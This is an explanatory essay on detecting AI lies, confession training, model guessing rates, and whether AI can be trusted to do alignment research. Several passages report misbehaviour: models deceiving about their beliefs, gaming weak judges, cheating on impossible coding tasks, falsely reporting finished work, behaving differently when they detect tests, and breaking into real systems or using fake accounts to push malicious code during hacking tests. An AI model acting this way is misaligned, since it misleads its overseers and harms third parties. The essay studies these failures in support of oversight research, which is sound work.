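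The researchers suggest that some of the supposed lies were not lies. A model might agree with a user as a reflex, or its beliefs might change with the role it plays. It might also have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, the researchers taught a model by example that a star marks the correct option, then put the star on a wrong option. The model chose that option and gave reasons based on the subject of the question, without mentioning the star. If it couldn't tell that the star had influenced it, no amount of training on "Did you lie?" would teach it to report this.

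### Reading the written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In Cooney and colleagues' experiment, a model that hid its belief about the user's gender wrote in its reasoning that it knew she was a woman and should deny knowing. An AI judge can catch this lie by reading that reasoning, without access to the model's activations.

The judge's 82% in the table is probably too favourable. To make sure the models were really lying, Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which also gave an advantage to any detector that reads the reasoning. Written reasoning may also leave out what determined the answer, as in the explanations that never mentioned the star, and some companies don't show it to users.

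A judge can also detect lies well by checking facts. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to detect lies told by several AI models. The research group EleutherAI came second on the public leaderboard by using a small trusted model to judge much larger ones. The small model first answered each question without seeing the larger model's reply. It then listed the claims in the reply and looked for any that were confidently stated but false. This method rated lies as more likely to be dishonest than honest answers 92.6% of the time, and adding evidence from inside the larger model raised this only to 94.5%.

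This works because most lies in the contest contradicted facts that the judge knew. The method therefore checks the claim itself, and it doesn't help when the judge doesn't know the answer. EleutherAI doubts that a weaker judge could cope with lies about new research or matters of judgment. It also notes that an AI working on a long task might mislead people by leaving things out, without stating anything clearly false.

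### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for admitting faults. After the model answers, it writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it was unsure. Another model scores the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report affects the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

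OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

The idea depends on honesty being easier than a convincing lie. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with expected rewards. If the judge would accept a false report half the time and an honest one more often than that, honesty has the higher expected reward. In one experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a judge that was bad at counting scored it. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the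 judge often believed it. The same weak judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. Even that judge could confirm a miscount once the model had pointed it out.

When nobody could confirm a fault, it is less clear that confessing is easier for a model than hiding it. In most of the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests, the model was confused or had not noticed its mistake. Barak and colleagues note that a model might also answer every question in a confession report honestly and still leave out a problem nobody had thought to ask about. They found that a model's written reasoning often revealed what had influenced an answer better than its confession did.

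Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) questioned 14 models with implanted bad habits and found that their confession rates varied greatly with the habit and the wording of the question. A comparison model with no such habit gave a specific, alarming confession that matched nothing its makers had implanted. A confession is therefore a reason to investigate, but someone still has to check it against what the model did.

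*Split Personality Training* (2026) keeps the honest reporter more separate by training it as an add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. The training therefore can't change that answer.

Developers might also use a lie detector's verdicts as a reward in training. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), this can reduce deception under certain conditions, such as when the detector catches a large share of lies. Otherwise, the training may teach a model to deceive without being caught, and the developers would then lose the detector as an independent check.

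### When the model believes a falsehood

If the chatbot had learned from an outdated guideline that everyone should stop apixaban five days before surgery, it would give that answer with or without pressure, and its answers to related questions would be consistent. A perfect probe would show that it represented the claim as true, its written reasoning would support the answer, and asking it to confess would reveal no lie. All five methods would correctly clear it of lying, because the answer is a mistake.

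How much a lie detector helps therefore depends on how much the model knows. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 85 are right, ten are honest mistakes and five are lies. A perfect detector removes the five lies, which raises the share of right answers from 85% to 89%. But it still accepts ten of the 15 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 67%. If a better-informed model told five lies but made only one honest mistake, 94 of the 95 answers left by the detector would be right. Lie detection should thus become more useful as models learn more, provided that the detectors remain accurate.

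Friedl and colleagues similarly prove that a sufficiently capable model with enough information to work out the answer will be right whenever it is honest. But it is hard to tell whether a model meets those conditions on a question that people can't answer themselves.

### Confidence and guessing

A model can also mislead people by sounding sure when it is guessing. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, an answer is honest if it is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. If a chatbot gives "two days" a 30% chance of being right and every other interval a lower chance, then "two days" is an honest answer, even if it leaves out the 30%, which the woman would want to know.

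Models can often roughly estimate how likely they are to be right, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that these estimates improve as models get larger. But training can discourage them from expressing uncertainty. If a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average. If a wrong answer lost a point and "I don't know" still scored zero, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

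Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge in more than 40 subjects that also measures guessing. At its launch, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis found large differences between leading models in late October and November 2026. The last column below shows what those rates would mean if every model knew the answer to 60% of the questions, an invented figure.

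| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know | Share of its answers that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 97% |

If *c* is the share of questions a model answers correctly and *h* is its guessing rate, the share of its answers that are right is *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*h*). A low guessing rate makes a model's answers more reliable, but it doesn't show that the model knows much. A model that declined nearly every question would have a low guessing rate and be of little use. Earlier in 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B, while Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly (67%).

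These rates come from factual questions with an answer key, and a chatbot may guess more or less often about blood thinners. The woman can ask it how sure it is, but an answer of 90% is informative only if the model has been right about nine times in ten when it gave that figure on similar questions. Someone who knows the correct answers has to check that first.

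## Can people judge AI research on whether AI is safe?

When the woman on apixaban asked her question, researchers had already counted how many of 3,007 patients came to harm when they followed a plan for stopping drugs like hers. An AI company that asks whether its next model is safe has no such record, because nobody has used that model yet. But companies plan to have AI do much of the research on this question. They would be taking one AI's advice on whether to trust another, and might find out that the advice was wrong only after acting on it.

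*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe how a company might automate it. The company starts with an AI agent that it has confirmed is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Human researchers and that agent study its successor and produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the next agent, with people doing a smaller share of the work each time.

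An agent that was already scheming could sabotage this research. Or the research could simply fail, in which case the company would at least know that it had no solution. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. They argue that agents with no intention of harming anyone could still help produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety assessment depends on tasks that people judge with systematic errors.
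2. When AI does the research, those errors become harder to catch.
3. People cannot safely correct them by trial and error.
4. No existing method reliably trains an AI to do these tasks well.

### What the tests leave open

The tasks in the first premise are fuzzy, meaning they lack clear criteria for success. One such task is deciding what a test result implies about the thing people care about. A company can't test whether an AI would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance to, so researchers measure substitutes, such as scores on honesty tests, and have to judge how much these reveal.

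Experts at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute recently disagreed about what test results showed about AI safety. The institute had tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both teams found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because training had improved them or because they had realised they were being tested. Both explanations fit the results, but only the first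 gives much reason to expect good behaviour outside a test.

Tasks that look clearly defined can require similar judgments. An agent told to search for misbehaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret what the model did. At first, people would make the most important judgments themselves. Later, agents would invent the measures of safety and write the assessments, and any flaw in a measure would affect all the research that relied on it.

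Experts can share a mistaken belief for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

### Five reasons why AI's errors may be harder to catch

Human researchers make mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect more trouble with mistakes in AI research:

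- *Optimisation pressure.* Training rewards work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- *Alien mistakes.* An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check.
- *Correlated work.* Agents that share training data and internal weights are likely to make the same errors.
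- *Volume.* Agents can produce far more research than people can review carefully, and a larger body of evidence has more hidden connections.
- *Arguments that people can't follow.* Aligning an AI far more capable than people may require concepts that no human reviewer understands.

The first reason has the best experimental support. Wen and colleagues found that training on a flawed reward made a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. For the other reasons, the paper mostly offers plausible mechanisms. It also cites developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models often misreport difficult work, but people caught those cases. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

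Anthropic has already run into the problem of volume. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August while collecting files for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them.

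It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four known incidents is weaker evidence than it sounds. A search with a 75% chance of finding each incident would find all four about 32% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would about 6% of the time. The unknown incidents might also be harder to recognise than the known ones. But the company could not have searched on this scale without AI, and preparing files for outsiders exposed the first search's mistake.

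### Five tests that share an assumption

A safety assessment can reach the wrong conclusion even if every study in it is sound, because researchers can make mistakes when they combine the results. Suppose they run five tests for a dangerous flaw, and each test misses the flaw one time in ten. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵). But suppose all five rely on the assumption that the model behaves the same whether or not it detects signs of a test. If each test misses the flaw exactly when that assumption is false, all five will miss it together about one time in ten.

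In practice, tests will usually fall somewhere in between. If *s* is the chance that a shared assumption is wrong and defeats every test, and *m* is the chance that a test misses the flaw for its own separate reasons, the chance that all five miss it is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*⁵.

The table applies this to a model that has a 20% chance of being flawed before testing. In every row, each test misses the flaw 10% of the time and never raises a false alarm.

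| Relation between the tests | Chance that all five miss a flaw | Chance of a flaw after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 1% chance that a shared assumption defeats them all | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |
| All fail together | 1 in 10 | 1 in 41 |

Even a 1% chance that the tests share an error makes the model about 1,000 times as likely to be flawed as you would calculate by assuming the tests are independent. Adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps, because the chance that they all miss the flaw can't fall below *s*, the chance of a shared error. The same limit applies to a jury of AI judges with shared errors, but here the people who design the tests may not know what assumption the tests share.

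Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe, unknown misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how the new models were trained, and tests of their alignment. It rates such misalignment as "unlikely" on two of these grounds and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Combining these ratings into "very unlikely" is reasonable if the lines of evidence are at least partly independent. But if both older and newer models recognised that they were being tested, the experience with earlier models and the alignment tests would both be weaker evidence for the same reason. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

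Relying on a few key studies would make the evidence easier to combine, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would have to trust whoever chose the studies. The connections between studies can also change suddenly. For instance, if a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

### Learning from failure

Physicists abandoned the aether because experiments contradicted it, and the mistake did little harm in the meantime. Researchers who try to make AI more capable get quick feedback, since a bad idea usually leads to lower scores. But alignment researchers may not find out that a safety assessment was too optimistic until a company has deployed the model, and by then the damage might be irreversible.

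This premise is strongest for a single, disastrous failure, since smaller failures provide feedback. After the Mythos 5 incident, for example, the institute stopped enabling internet access by default in its hacking tests. Whether such lessons are enough depends on how closely small failures resemble the disastrous one. Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to spot, because their intentions are explicit in their written reasoning or their deception is clumsy. Methods that work on these models might fail on one with hidden intentions and more skilful deception.

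If people can't rely on correcting errors afterwards, the agents need to do the fuzzy tasks well the first time. One way to train them is on easier tasks, in the hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might be trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then asked to design a better test. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn the wrong thing. Nobody can directly measure how well it does on the harder task, either.

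Debate and similar methods would split an assessment into parts that people can judge. Some parts would still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a large one. Splitting helps if people judge each part better than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether people do, and add that existing methods have no satisfactory way to recombine correlated probabilities.

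They propose experiments that could measure some of these problems. A team could tell an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and see how many a second team finds with AI assistance. Researchers could also give agents problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so the researchers know the true results but the agents haven't seen them.

### Should AI do this research anyway?

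Supporters of the plan can reply that people already judge research they couldn't have produced. Funding bodies, for example, assess work in dozens of specialties, and Bowkis and colleagues compare people's role in the later stages to theirs. But funders can usually wait to see whether other scientists confirm a result, and they can survive having backed some bad projects.

Another reply is that AI agents can be improved in small steps. In 2022, Jan Leike set himself the modest goal of aligning an AI that could make more progress on alignment than people can, without first solving the problem for every future system. If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, the previous agent and its human colleagues may be able to understand it. However, they have to succeed every time. If each assessment has a 2% chance of wrongly approving a misaligned successor, and the errors are independent,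 the chance of avoiding such an error for ten generations is about 82%. Once approved, a misaligned agent would also help assess the agents after it.

AI can also look for flaws in AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. The review is useful if it points to an error that people can confirm. A review that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because Claude may have the same blind spots as the models being assessed and the agents that helped with the research.

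The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that evaluation is a serious problem but thinks "we have a real shot". In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he argues for trying because people may not be able to do enough of the work themselves in time. He would start with empirical research, where experiments give clearer feedback, and use the resulting AI to help with more conceptual questions. This order makes sense because an AI that runs experiments well can be useful before anyone trusts its opinion on whether a model is safe. The first premise of Bowkis and colleagues still applies, though, because someone has to decide what the experiments imply about a more capable model.

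A reader of Carlsmith's essay warned that research on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Companies can judge capability research by a measure as simple as revenue, and can try again when it fails. If the reader is right, automation could widen the gap between what AI can do and what people know about its safety. Supporters of automating safety research can reply that companies will automate capability research in any case, so leaving safety research to people would widen the gap even more.

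Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the plan because he thinks training an AI to produce solutions that people can't verify teaches it to exploit their mistakes. He has also long argued that people must align the first dangerously capable AI on the first try. Lermen (2026), in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, similarly warns of a failure from which people could not recover, because oversight breaks down at scale while AI speeds up its own improvement. Bowkis and colleagues are less pessimistic and think that solving the problems they describe would make automated research more likely to succeed.

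Much of this dispute is about whether people would notice in time that their judgment was no longer reliable. Leike would discard any work that people can't evaluate. That protects against arguments that reviewers know they can't follow, but not against ones they wrongly think they understand. A company under pressure to release a model may also be unwilling to discard the only evidence that the model is safe.

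### An outside review of Anthropic's claim

In METR's review of the August *Risk Report*, outsiders tried to judge a company's claim of safety. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". The new estimate covered the period up to 15 July and included an unreleased model called Model 2.

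*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers described it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

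Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

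Their reason for agreeing matters for the next model. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, a more capable model trained the same way might be safe too. But if it is safe because it can't do enough damage, that reason stops applying as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose an outsider is 80% sure that a company's claim of low risk is correct. If reviewers endorse 95% of correct claims and 20% of incorrect ones, their endorsement raises the outsider's confidence to 95%. If they endorse 70% of incorrect ones, that confidence rises only to 84%. Nobody knows the real endorsement rates, because measuring them would require a set of models whose true risk was known.

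One reason to doubt any such review is that the models may behave well only when they recognise a test. METR (2026) raised this in March as its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

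### More access for the reviewers

Reviewers who get more evidence can still face the fuzzy task of deciding what it means. Jurkovic and colleagues had seen one document. METR got much more access for a separate study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the additional evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

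Readers had even less evidence than METR, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms, but readers had to take its interpretation largely on trust.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

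Some critics think that METR is too close to Anthropic to judge it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they don't show that its findings are too kind. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said that the equivalent section in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

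Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that scientists outside AI companies can form their own views and tell which evaluators are competent. These scientists would have less to gain from fast progress than company employees. They would face the same uncertainty about what the tests mean, but they might question an assumption that Anthropic and METR share.
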